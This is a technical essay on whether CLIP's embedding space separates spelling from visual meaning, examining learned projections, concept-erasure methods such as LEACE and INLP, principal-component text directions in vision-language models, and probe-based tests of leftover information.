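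### A labelled apple in four dimensions

A visual projection corrects the classification of the labelled apple if the written word acts only through its letters, but not if it acts only through its meaning. A real word may act through both. Let the four axes represent the look of an apple, the look of an iPod, the spelling "apple" and the spelling "ipod". The class texts weight look and spelling equally, so "apple" is (1, 0, 1, 0)/√2 and "iPod" is (0, 1, 0, 1)/√2.

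If the label contributes only its letters, the embedding of the labelled apple is (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). "iPod" then scores 0.57 and "apple" scores 0.42, and keeping only the first two axes corrects the error. A spelling projection keeps the last two axes and gives "iPod", which is correct if the question is what the label says.

Now suppose that the written word also evokes the look of an iPod. Its total strength is still 0.8, but part of it now lies on the iPod's visual axis, so the image is (0.6, 0.48, 0, 0.64). The full cosines are 0.42 for "apple" and 0.79 for "iPod", a wider gap in favor of the wrong answer than before. On the two visual axes the image is (0.6, 0.48), which has a length of 0.77, and the cosines are 0.78 for "apple" and 0.62 for "iPod". The classification is correct again, although some of the word's meaning remains after its spelling is removed. If the evoked part grew beyond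 0.6, "iPod" would have the higher cosine even on the visual axes.

A different projection does better. In this second case, writing "ipod" always moves an image along (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), and writing "apple" moves it along (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0). Two directions are perpendicular to both of these movements:

v₁ = (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0)

v₂ = (0, 0.8, 0, −0.6)

A projection that keeps only v₁ and v₂ removes everything the writing adds, including the evoked iPod. The labelled apple is then at (0.48, 0).

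| Effect of the written word | Directions kept | Cosine with "apple" | Cosine with "iPod" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | all four axes | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Letters only | two look axes | 1 | 0 |
| Letters and meaning | all four axes | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Letters and meaning | two look axes | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Letters and meaning | v₁ and v₂ | 1 | 0 |

Under the tilted projection, a clean photograph of an apple, (1, 0, 0, 0), keeps 80% of its length, but the class texts keep only 14%, because each text points in almost the same direction as the movement that its written name causes. The cosines don't show this loss of length. Any small error in a text embedding would be large compared with what is left, which would be a reason not to tilt the projection very far in real data.

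Training on the 2022 examples may also do little to tilt it. L1 brings the written-on photograph close to the clean one, so it favors removing whatever the writing adds, including evoked objects. But half of the strings are nonsense and presumably evoke nothing, and most of the English words don't name an ImageNet class. The examples therefore contain few cases like "ipod", where the written word moves a photograph towards photographs of real iPods. A projection fitted to them could remove letters thoroughly and still leave much of this effect.

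### Whether the two subspaces are perpendicular

The penalty makes the directions within each matrix perpendicular, but it has no term that compares a spelling direction with a visual one, and Materzyńska and colleagues fitted the two matrices separately. The training therefore doesn't require the two subspaces to be perpendicular to each other, though they could be, since 64 + 256 = 320 dimensions fit into 512. In describing their method's limitations, the researchers nonetheless write that it "delivers orthogonal subspaces of the CLIP vector space".

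The opposite signs in the two formulas give some reason to expect different directions, because a direction that helps match a photograph with the string on it lowers the spelling loss and raises the visual loss. The validation results also suggest that the two subspaces share little usable information. The spelling projection classified only 0.19% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and the visual projection matched only 0.09% of nonsense word images with their strings. However, two subspaces can be useful for different tasks without being perpendicular.

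Principal angles would settle the geometry. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. A subspace of 64 dimensions and one of 256 have 64 such angles. To compute them, let Qₛ and Qᵥ be matrices whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the spelling and visual subspaces. The singular values of

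QₛQᵥᵀ

are the cosines of the principal angles. If they are all 0, the subspaces are perpendicular. If they are all 1, the visual subspace contains the whole spelling subspace.

Values in between need a baseline. For two random subspaces of these sizes in 512 dimensions, the average squared cosine is 256/512 = 0.5, and the angles range from about 24 to 66 degrees. An average well below 0.5 would suggest that training had moved the two subspaces apart. The comparison is rough because CLIP's embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, while principal angles weight all directions equally. Materzyńska and colleagues report no principal angles, but they released their code, so anyone who trains the two matrices can compute the angles with a few more lines.

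In the apple example, perpendicular subspaces would actually be a disadvantage. Suppose again that written words evoke objects. A visual projection that removes the whole effect of the writing has to keep v₁ and v₂. A spelling projection that ignores objects completely has to keep the two spelling axes. Their product is

QₛQᵥᵀ = [ −0.6, 0 ; 0, −0.6 ]

Both singular values are 0.6, so both principal angles are about 53 degrees. Each projection does its job perfectly, even though the subspaces are far from perpendicular. Making them perpendicular would damage one of the two projections. If the spelling projection kept its axes, the visual projection would have to return to the two look axes, where it would also pick up the evoked iPod. If the visual projection kept v₁ and v₂, the spelling projection would have to use (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), and would then also respond to a plain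 photograph of an iPod.

How far this applies to CLIP depends on how much words and objects overlap in its embedding space. Some visual properties seem to occupy orthogonal subspaces. In *The Independent Compositional Subspace Hypothesis for the Structure of CLIP's Last Layer*, Wolff et al. report that color, size, counting, camera view and pattern are essentially orthogonal to one another and to the subject of the image. Their five properties don't include spelling, which is a harder case because a written word, unlike a camera view, can name the subject.

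Some later methods do penalise overlap between subspaces. *TokenCLIP* (2025), which detects anomalies in industrial and medical images, uses a penalty to keep its learned text subspaces from overlapping too much. *TokenCLIP* argues that the subspaces need only be sufficiently separate, and that they can specialise well without becoming more orthogonal. The equivalent for the spelling and visual matrices would be to train both together and add ‖WₛWᵥᵀ‖² to the loss, with a weight that allows some overlap.

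Perpendicular directions would not make the two kinds of information statistically independent either. In photographs of shops, the word "bakery" tends to appear with bread, so the spelling coordinates would help to predict the visual ones whatever the angle between the subspaces. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) measures this difference directly in a small classifier that reduces CLIP features to eight dimensions. A penalty on the classifier's weights made the eight directions perpendicular, with a deviation of 0.00, but the values they produced across images still deviated by 2.64. A penalty on the values themselves reduced that figure to 0.43 but made the weights less perpendicular.

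The angle between the two subspaces matters little to someone who needs only one of the projections. For example, *ASAP* (2024), a tool for studying AI-generated pictures, applies the "forget to spell" matrix to CLIP's embeddings to remove textual information before it trains a detector of fake images. Only the amount of textual information left in the visual subspace matters for this purpose. The angle does matter to someone who wants to split an embedding into two parts without counting anything twice. They could instead use the spelling projection and the remainder left after subtracting it from the embedding, but this remainder has 448 dimensions and keeps any spelling information that the 64 chosen directions missed.

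## Finding text directions from paired images and labelled examples

Materzyńska and colleagues trained their projections on 1.28 million photographs and had to choose among six losses. Simple averages and standard matrix routines can find text directions with far less computation, sometimes from a few hundred images. But some of these methods remove only the information about whether an image contains writing and leave the information about which word is written.

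### The mean difference

Suppose that someone has n photographs with writing and a copy of each without it. If xᵢ is the embedding of a photograph and xᵢ′ that of its copy, the differences and their average are

Δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ′

δ = (1/n) Σᵢ Δᵢ

The vector δ is the mean difference. The following projection deletes it from any embedding x:

x → x − δ (δ · x) / (δ · δ)

The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two group averages, so δ can also be computed from unpaired images with and without writing. But photographs with writing show more shops, bottles and book covers, and these objects then contribute to δ. In paired images, the same objects appear on both sides, so their contributions mostly cancel.

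*LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness, exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. For any convex measure of error, a linear predictor does at least as badly as it would if every embedding were replaced by its group's average. If the averages are equal, that replacement would make the predictor give the same output for every image, which is no better than a constant guess. Deleting δ makes the two averages equal, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess about whether an image contains writing, at least on the images used to calculate δ.

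Zero-shot classification also uses linear scores, apart from the rescaling to length one. After the deletion, images with and without writing therefore have the same average score for "iPod" and for every other class. But these averages are taken over all the words in the sample, so an image labelled "iPod" can still score much too high for "iPod" if images with other words score lower. This means the guarantee offers little protection against typographic attacks.

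### Principal components of the differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) can find several text directions at once. The first component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to the earlier ones. Removing the top N components u₁, …, u_N of the differences from a vector h gives

h → h − Σⱼ (h · uⱼ) uⱼ

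These components can capture effects that δ misses. If two words shift embeddings in opposite directions, the shifts cancel in the average but both add to the variance. But ordinary PCA subtracts the average, so it can miss the shift that all words share. Removing δ along with the components solves this and restores the guarantee against linear probes for the presence of writing.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, applied PCA to five chat models that accept images: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B. Their photographs came from EgoTextVQA, a collection of first-person views containing signs, labels and screens. They enlarged the marked text regions by 10% and had an image-editing model paint over them. They calculated the components from 315 images and tested the models on others. During the tests, they removed the components from the image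 and prompt vectors at chosen layers, and kept removing them while the model wrote its answer.

These vectors come from the language model's residual stream, which each layer updates, not from CLIP's output embedding. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the stream has 2,560 numbers for every token, whereas CLIP ViT-B/32 represents a whole image with 512. The experiment shows the method can work in a related kind of network, but its percentages don't apply to CLIP.

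In layer 17 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B, the first component explained 72.9% of the variance in the differences. Removing the top components from a single layer lowered reading accuracy by up to 69.6 percentage points. To rule out traces of the painting as the cause, Steinberg and Gal hid the text with a second editing model and with a simple blur, and got similar results. When they painted over regions of the same size without text, the first component explained only 12.3% of the variance, and removing the components lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 points. The directions therefore seem to be specific to text.

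Steinberg and Gal also applied the same directions to two other reading tests, OCRBench, which includes irregular and artistic lettering, and InfoVQA, which uses infographics. Reading accuracy on OCRBench and InfoVQA fell by 30.8 and 22.0 points respectively in Qwen3-VL-4B, by 20.0 and 72.0 in Qwen3-VL-2B, by 69.0 and 29.0 in InternVL, and by 4.0 and 18.0 in Phi-4. Each figure is for the layer with the largest drop, which in Qwen3-VL-4B was layer 18 on the original photographs, layer 30 on OCRBench and layer 4 on InfoVQA. The drops would probably be smaller if the layer had to be chosen in advance.

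The side effects differed widely between models. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the removal on tests of counting objects, judging spatial relations and answering general questions about photographs.

| Model | Layers | Components | Counting | Spatial relations | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | 5 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
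| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 5 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 5 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | 3 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 1 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

In Qwen3-VL-4B, the removal lowered reading accuracy by 56.2 points and slightly improved two of the three other abilities. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text competes with other visual information for space in the stream. But the improvement in counting looks fragile, since extending the removal by one layer, to layers 17–20, lowered counting accuracy by 18.5 points. Two of the published tables are also inconsistent for several settings. For layer 19 alone, one implies a gain of 4.8 points in counting and the other a gain of 0.2.

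All three abilities collapsed in InternVL. Steinberg and Gal attribute this to the model taking in all the image information at the first layer, so that text is still tightly mixed with everything else in layer 2. Qwen3-VL, by contrast, adds image information over several layers. A result in their appendix complicates this explanation. Removing five components from layers 19–22 of InternVL lowered reading accuracy by 73.2 points but left the other three scores within four points of their original values. If that figure is correct, text can be separated in InternVL too, but only later in the network.

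### Erasing a labelled property

Concept erasure starts from labels, such as "contains writing" or "contains no writing", and doesn't need paired images. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes predictive methods, which work against a trained classifier, from covariance-based methods, which use statistics of the data to calculate which directions to delete.

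Iterative null-space projection (INLP), a predictive method from 2020, trains a linear classifier for the property and deletes the direction w given by its weights:

x → x − w (w · x) / (w · w)

It then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the process until the classifiers do no better than guessing. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds guarantees only the removal of the directions those classifiers used, so a new linear classifier may still succeed.

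LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a covariance-based method that needs only one step. For a yes-or-no property, its formula reduces to

x → x − δ (w · (x − μ)) / (w · δ), with w = C⁻¹δ

where μ is the average embedding and C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The vector w is also the direction that a classifier fitted by least squares would use. LEACE thus measures the property along the classifier's direction but subtracts it along the mean difference. It gives the same guarantee against all linear predictors as deleting δ. Among all the linear maps with an offset that achieve this, it changes the embeddings least, in terms of average squared distance.

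A two-dimensional example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose the overall average is zero and the two groups' averages differ by δ = (1, 0). Within each group, each coordinate has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The least-squares classifier uses the direction (1, −0.8).

- Deleting the mean difference turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂).
- One round of INLP leaves the group averages 0.62 apart, so a new classifier can still detect the property. A second round removes this gap but deletes everything else as well.
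- LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂). The averages are now equal, and the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts is still there.

INLP can remove far more dimensions than necessary. *LEACE* compares INLP with its own method on erasing 18 grammatical categories, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, after which a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

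*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests this guarantee on photographs of faces in the two cases it doesn't cover, nonlinear predictors and new data, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and three other encoders. For CLIP, the test uses the 768 numbers of the class token before the final projection. The measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Linear probes for the erased facial attributes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces. Small neural networks still scored between 0.863 and 0.903, so a nonlinear classifier trained on the erased embeddings is likely to recover much of what LEACE removed.

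Erasing a property can also damage information about things that tend to occur with it. In chest X-rays, drainage tubes are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. In the same work, erasing the presence of a tube from another encoder's embeddings lowered the AUC of a linear probe for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant of LEACE that removes only the differences found within each diagnosis group kept the AUC at 0.865. Writing raises the same problem because it is more common on bottles than on dogs. Unless the images are paired, erasing "contains writing" may remove part of what distinguishes a bottle.

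### Whether there is text and which word it is

A written word can shift an embedding in a way common to all words and also in a way specific to that word. For an image with the word w, the difference from its clean copy is then

Δ = m + v_w + noise

where m is the common shift and the specific shifts v_w average to zero over the vocabulary. The mean difference estimates m alone. One direction can therefore be enough to represent that text is present.

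Suppose the average shift m is (3, 0) and two words have the specific shifts (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the first axis accounts for 90% of the squared length. Even with that axis deleted, a probe can still tell the words apart perfectly by the sign of the second coordinate. A direction can thus account for most of what writing changes without containing any information about which word was written. Ordinary PCA would subtract m first and choose the second axis as its first component. The meaning of a figure like 72.9% therefore depends on whether the average was subtracted, which Steinberg and Gal don't specify.

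A real vocabulary needs many more directions than this example, because the average embeddings of k different words can differ along as many as k − 1 directions. Fewer directions can be enough to tell words apart. The 64 dimensions of the 2022 spelling projection were enough to match most of some 20,000 nonsense strings with their text. Erasing the identity of the word, however, requires removing every direction in which the averages differ. If LEACE used a separate label for each of several thousand words, their averages could differ along all 512 dimensions of CLIP's embedding, and perfect erasure would then map every image to the same point. Labelling the letter in each position instead would limit the loss to at most 260 directions for words of up to ten letters, because there are 260 combinations of letter and position.

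Steinberg and Gal may have been able to suppress reading by removing so few directions because a chat model has to find the text and carry it through to its answer. Interrupting any step can stop the model from reading even if the letters are still represented. Steinberg and Gal measured the models' answers and didn't train probes to check whether the word was still in the stream. One of their results is hard to explain by the amount of information deleted. Removing only the first component from layers 16–20 of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered reading accuracy by 86.1 points, whereas removing the first three lowered it by 76.3. Zero-shot classification with CLIP has no later steps to interrupt, so if the shift specific to "iPod" remains in the embedding, it directly raises the score for "iPod".

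A single text direction can also fail to detect writing. In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to find the image patches that contain text by using one mean text direction for each of CLIP's attention heads. The AUC was between 0.37 and 0.65, so the direction sometimes did worse than chance. Features that respond to particular words reached 0.74 to 0.92. Liu and colleagues explain that the mean direction "washes out" over the word-selective features, as one would expect if m is small compared with the specific shifts. They report only these ranges, not results for individual models.

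Two of their other experiments fit this explanation. In one, they used images containing 100 different words to examine the features that respond to text in one layer of ViT-B/16. For 69% of these features, at least half of the ten images that activated them most strongly contained the same word. The heads as a whole are much less selective. When scrambled letter shapes replaced real words, the ranking of heads by their response to text stayed almost the same in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.978) and changed somewhat more in ViT-H/14 (0.794). A head's overall activity may therefore indicate that text is present, while the direction of its output depends on the word.

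This is compatible with the strong first component in Qwen3-VL-4B. Liu and colleagues looked for individual patches inside CLIP's heads, while Steinberg and Gal compared whole images in a language model. The common shift may be large in the language model and small in CLIP's heads.

In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) wrote one of six ratings, such as "Rate this image as 8/10", on street photographs and trained linear probes to identify the number from the vectors of five chat models. In each model, the probes were at least 99.95% accurate at the best layer, but the first component accounted for only 12% to 25% of the variance in the two models for which Shalankin reports it. This share isn't comparable with 72.9%, because it comes from the full vectors, which also vary with everything else in the photographs. Still, the results show that a probe can identify the text almost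 perfectly even when no single direction accounts for most of the variance.

Removing the identity of words may also remove information about objects. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, found that the attention heads chat models need for reading are also used to name objects. When they made these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B attend to a bird's wing instead of a word, the model answered "feathers". Editing vectors in the subspace that such heads read also made Qwen3-VL-2B describe an ant as an iPod. These results again concern the language model's stream, where the model has to turn all visual input into words, so information about words and objects may overlap less in CLIP's embedding.

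### Choosing a method

With paired images, the mean difference is the natural starting point. It is enough if the aim is only to stop linear probes from detecting whether an image contains writing. Defending against typographic attacks also requires the principal components, calculated from pairs with many different words. The number of components to remove should depend on both clean and attacked accuracy, measured on images that weren't used to find the components. A few hundred pairs can be enough, as in Steinberg and Gal's experiment. Their test with text-free regions is worth copying to check that the components don't represent traces of the editing.

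When images are labelled but not paired, LEACE is the better choice, and INLP has no clear advantage. If writing is more common on some objects than on others, LEACE's within-group variant can be fitted within object classes. LEACE needs many more images than the embedding has dimensions, because its error on new images grows with the ratio of dimensions to images.

If neither pairs nor labels are available, the easiest option is to make pairs by drawing random words on ordinary photographs. The words should vary in typeface, size, color and position, or the directions may describe only one style of lettering. The same pairs can supply part of the data for the contrastively trained matrices, which take more work to fit but learn directly from the spelling of each string.

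## Measuring how cleanly spelling and visual meaning separate

A projection meant to separate spelling from visual meaning in CLIP's embedding can fail in three ways. It may damage the ability it should keep, leave in place the ability it should remove, or score about the same as a projection onto any other subspace of the same size. Materzyńska and colleagues published enough figures to check their projections for the first two problems, but they didn't test for the third.

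### The published scores

Two tables in the 2022 study, one for each projection, show how the scores change as the researchers add or subtract losses. Arrows above the columns show which scores should rise and which should fall. In the table for the visual projection, the arrows point the wrong way, implying, for example, that accuracy on clean photographs should fall. They are identical to the arrows in the spelling table, so the researchers probably copied them from there. In the text, the researchers state the opposite aims for the visual projection, and those are clearly correct.

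The table below compares unmodified CLIP with the researchers' two final projections. All scores are percentages. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for real words and the second is for nonsense strings.

| Test | CLIP (512 dimensions) | Spelling subspace (64) | Visual subspace (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo to class name | 56.72 | 0.19 | 50.37 |
| Photo with string to class name | 33.04 | 0.13 | 40.62 |
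| Word image to string | 76.27 / 61.88 | 91.89 / 88.15 | 1.39 / 0.09 |
| Photo with string to string | 62.57 / 48.52 | 90.30 / 84.77 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
| Photo with string to word image | 98.87 / 95.64 | 99.55 / 99.10 | 9.14 / 1.98 |
| Photo with string to clean photo | 89.97 / 89.53 | 1.21 / 0.98 | 97.84 / 98.42 |

Random guessing would score 0.1% in the first two rows, which have 1,000 classes, and about 0.005% in the matching tests, which have 20,258 candidates. A score of 1% in the matching tests is therefore about 200 times chance, though very small compared with CLIP's.

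### The spelling subspace

The spelling projection matches word images to strings more accurately than CLIP does, by 15.62 points for real words and 26.27 points for nonsense strings. The gap between real words and nonsense shrinks from 14.39 points to 3.74, so accuracy in this subspace seems to depend much less on whether a string is a familiar word. Accuracy also improves for strings drawn on photographs, where the background could easily have interfered.

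At the same time, the ability to name objects almost disappears, and it takes little training to remove it. A version trained only to match word images with strings, and on no photographs, classified 0.99% of clean photographs correctly. It matched 4.29% of photographs with a real word on them to their clean originals, compared with 89.97% for CLIP. If reading and recognising objects relied on the same directions, training for reading alone should have preserved more of the ability to recognise objects.

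However, the 0.19% figure may overstate how complete the removal is. Zero-shot classification compares a photograph with class names, and in the spelling subspace the embedding of a class name mostly represents its letters. A photograph of a beagle usually has no letters to compare with "beagle", so the comparison would fail even if the subspace still contained information about dogs. Matching photographs with other photographs avoids this problem, and the spelling subspace scores 1.21% on that test, about 245 times the guessing rate. Even that test may underestimate what is left, because only one photograph in each pair has writing on it, and this subspace is very sensitive to writing.

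### The visual subspace

Drawing a string on the photographs costs CLIP 56.72 − 33.04 = 23.68 points of accuracy. The visual projection raises accuracy on the same photographs by 40.62 − 33.04 = 7.58 points, so it recovers

7.58 / 23.68 = 32%

of the loss, or about a third. Accuracy on clean photographs falls to 50.37%, which leaves a gap of 9.75 points between photographs without and with writing. The projection thus ends up 16.10 points below CLIP's clean score. It loses 6.35 of these points even when there is no writing to ignore, and the other 9.75 only when there is.

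Writing lowers accuracy by 23.68 points in CLIP and by 9.75 points in the visual subspace, so the gap is 59% smaller. This looks better than a third, but the comparison has to include clean accuracy, because a projection that gave every photograph the same label would have no gap at all.

Some of the 9.75 points may come from the string covering part of the object in the photograph, rather than from CLIP reading the string. No projection can restore what the string hides, so if hidden objects account for several points of CLIP's original loss, the projection recovers more than a third of the recoverable part. Covering the same area with a meaningless pattern would measure how much of the loss comes from hiding the object, but the 2022 tables don't include such a test.

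The loss on clean photographs is more surprising than its size suggests, because training used ImageNet's class names and the test used new photographs of the same 1,000 classes, which should have helped. Azuma and Matsui found a larger average loss when they retested the method on ten datasets. Part of the ImageNet loss may come from ignoring writing that helps identify the object, such as a brand name on a bottle. A test using only photographs without writing would separate this from damage to object recognition.

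The other rows of the visual table show that removing more spelling worsened other results. Subtracting one loss made the final version much worse at reading, but also lowered accuracy by about a point on clean photographs and 0.77 points on photographs with strings. Subtracting two more reduced the share of real word images matched to their strings from 1.39% to 0.07%, but raised the share of photographs matched to the right word image from 9.14% to 10.45%, so a projection can retain less spelling by one test of reading and slightly more by another.

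### How far "cleanly separate" holds

Materzyńska and colleagues write in their abstract that their methods "cleanly separate" CLIP's spelling capabilities from its visual processing of natural images. The last row of the table is the best evidence for this. In the visual subspace, 97.84% of photographs with a real word added lie closest to their own original without the text, as do 98.42% of those with nonsense added. The projection fails on about 2% of these pairs, compared with about 10% for CLIP without it.

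Each projection beats CLIP on the matching tests it was trained for and scores a few percent or less on most of the others. The validation words were absent from training, so memorised vocabulary can't explain the results. If "capability" means what CLIP can do by comparing an image with a text, the spelling capability is almost absent from the visual subspace, where only 0.18% of photographs with a real word are matched to the right string.

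The projection matches photographs with added strings to their originals almost perfectly, yet the strings still eliminate a fifth of its correct classifications. This is possible because finding the original photograph is easier than choosing the right class name. Suppose a clean photograph of a beagle has a cosine of 0.29 with "beagle" and 0.28 with "basset hound". Adding writing can move the embedding enough to reverse that difference of 0.01, but far too little for another photograph to become its nearest neighbor. The match between photographs shows that the writing no longer dominates the embedding, but classification is a stricter test of whether its influence is gone.

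The same tables allow a rough comparison of leakage in the two directions. In the visual subspace, the most successful reading test matches a photograph with a real word to the corresponding word image, and it scores 9.2% of CLIP's result. In the spelling subspace, the match between photographs retains 1.3% of CLIP's score. With nonsense strings, the two figures are 2.1% and 1.1%, so most of the difference comes from real words. The visual subspace may drop letters fairly well but retain some of a word's meaning, or real words may leave a stronger trace because CLIP has learned them better.

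The spelling part of CLIP separates cleanly, at least by the tests in the table. It reads words better than CLIP does and barely recognises objects. The visual part separates less cleanly, since it recognises objects somewhat worse than CLIP does even in images without added text, and writing still misleads it. This may be partly because the visual subspace has four times as many dimensions as the spelling subspace, so it can hold more leftover spelling information. The researchers note in their limitations section that images generated with the visual projection still contain some text.

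### Why a failed match doesn't prove removal

All the reading scores in the table depend on whether the right answer ranks first by cosine similarity. The right answer can fail to rank first even when a projection preserves the relevant information.

In the visual subspace, for example, photographs bearing real words match the right string in 0.18% of cases and the right word image in 9.14%. Both tests use the same photographs and words, so the information needed for the higher score must also be present in the lower-scoring test, but the text encoder's embedding of the string doesn't align with it. The 0.18% alone would give the false impression that almost no information about the words remained.

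The match with word images also has a weakness, because both the object and the writing affect it. In the visual subspace, a photograph of a laptop marked "economics" might lie closer to the word image for "laptop" than to the one for "economics". The test would then count a failure even if the written word had clearly affected the photograph's embedding.

Such a comparison also misses inverted information, which can remain after training to maximise a loss. Suppose that a visual subspace has three dimensions, and that a photograph is at (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) with "economics" written on it and at (0.9, 0.4, −0.1) with "physics". The text embeddings are (0, 1, −0.1) for "economics" and (0, 1, 0.1) for "physics". The photograph marked "economics" then scores 0.39 with its own word and 0.41 with the other, and the photograph marked "physics" is mismatched in the same way. Matching accuracy is 0%,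 compared with 50% for guessing, but a probe that uses the sign of the third coordinate identifies the word every time.

Something like this happened in one of the rejected spelling projections. When it was trained with all six losses, its accuracy on clean photographs fell to 0.01%, or about 5 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The set has 50 photographs for each class, so a projection with no information about objects would classify about 50 correctly by chance. The rejected projection must therefore still have represented objects, in a form that pushed the right class name down the ranking. The final spelling projection's accuracy stays above chance.

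Low scores for naming objects need the same caution. Some of the errors may come from poor alignment between photographs and class names, in which case the visual subspace may contain more information about clean objects than the 50.37% score suggests. A user who trains a classifier on the projected embeddings might then lose less accuracy than one who relies on zero-shot classification.

### Newly trained probes

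Finding such leftovers requires training new probes on the projected embeddings. No published work up to December 2026 appears to have done this for the 2022 projections, or to have compared them with random subspaces of the same size. Liu and colleagues nevertheless credit the 2022 study with demonstrating that visual and lexical processing are separable. They measure what remains after their own intervention using zero-shot accuracy on the written word, which again depends on the text encoder.

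Training one probe for each letter position is easier than training one for whole words, which would need thousands of classes. Each probe has 26 possible answers and is trained on photographs bearing nonsense strings. Random letters prevent the probe from using meaning, and chance accuracy is 1/26, or 3.8%. The test should use new strings and photographs, so that the probe can't succeed by memorising particular images. A second set of probes should identify the object. Training both sets on the original embedding, the spelling subspace and the visual subspace would show how much information about spelling and objects each projection keeps.

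If A is a probe's accuracy and g the accuracy of guessing, one can define leakage as

leakage = (A_after − g) / (A_before − g)

The leakage is 0 if the projection has removed everything the probe could use, and 1 if it has removed nothing. For example, if a probe identified the first letter in 90% of cases before the projection and 20% afterwards, the leakage would be (20 − 3.8) / (90 − 3.8), or about 19%. A starting accuracy of 90% is plausible because Hufe and colleagues' probes identified written classes almost perfectly in unmodified models.

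Linear probes alone can miss a lot of the information about written words that remains in the visual subspace. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used a linear method to remove gender from word embeddings, but a nonlinear classifier could still identify it with more than 99% accuracy. They then designed an eraser that defeated one type of nonlinear classifier, but other types could still recover the information. In 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* still described the problem as largely open. A test of the visual subspace should therefore include several kinds of probe, and if they all fail, that would show only that those probes couldn't detect the writing.

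Probes with a fixed list of answers can also miss information useful for comparing two images. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) studies how far CLIP and other image encoders reveal people's identities. It measures how often a system accepts true matches when false ones must be rare, and whether someone can reconstruct identifying information from the embedding. For writing, the matching test would check whether two different photographs show the same unfamiliar string. A high score in the visual subspace would reveal leakage even if no probe could spell out the string.

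### Leakage in both directions

The closest published measurement is of a different method. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates writing from objects by comparing an image with its mirror image. Flipping an image makes most words unreadable but leaves objects such as dogs recognizable. The method therefore treats embedding dimensions whose sign changes after flipping as textual. The visual features combine the mirror image's embedding with the remaining dimensions of the original. The textual features keep the textual dimensions and use the difference between the two embeddings in the remaining ones.

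Zero-shot accuracy at recognizing the misleading words in real photographs was 36.38% for CLIP ViT-B/32, 5.29% for the visual features and 72.51% for the textual ones. Average accuracy on ten sets of ordinary photographs was 61.59% for CLIP, 61.95% for the visual features and 3.53% for the textual ones. Guessing would average about 2%, mainly because one of the sets has only ten classes. By these measures, the visual features remove most of the writing without reducing object recognition, unlike the 2022 projection. But the method needs two passes through the encoder for each image and isn't a fixed projection, so these results don't show that a suitable subspace exists.

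These figures also come from comparisons with text embeddings. Recognition of the written words was only 0.57% with the mirror image's embedding alone, even though the image still contains every letter, reversed. A probe trained on mirrored writing could perhaps read much of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot fully separate" the two kinds of features.

### Random subspaces of the same size

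Removing half of an embedding's dimensions may reduce accuracy whichever half is removed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a control for this in experiments on the language model BERT. Using INLP to remove information about grammatical relations took out 738 directions and reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.12% to 7.05%. Removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.31%, so most of the drop came from the number of directions removed. The choice of directions clearly mattered for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, where removing 264 directions reduced accuracy to 61.92%, compared with 89.65% for random ones.

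A repeat of the experiment strengthened the case for such controls. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) found that removing random directions did more damage than INLP for two of three grammatical properties. With a method based on class averages, removing grammatical relations took only 41 directions. Accuracy then fell to 79.49%, compared with 93.98% after removing 41 random directions. The researchers also trained new probes after each removal to check that the property was gone, which the CLIP study did not do.

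The control for CLIP would replace the two trained matrices with random ones that keep 64 and 256 dimensions, then repeat every test in the table. A random 256-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, half of the squared length of any vector, whether the vector represents writing or an object. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvements in the table, such as better reading in the spelling subspace or higher accuracy on photographs with strings of text in the visual one.

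If random 256-dimensional subspaces also lost about six points on clean photographs, the visual projection's loss would not be evidence that objects and writing share directions. A loss of only one or two points in the random subspaces would mean that the directions the visual projection deletes are unusually important for objects. In the spelling subspace, the drop to 0.19% is probably too large for size alone to explain, but testing random 64-dimensional subspaces would show how much of it comes from keeping so few dimensions.

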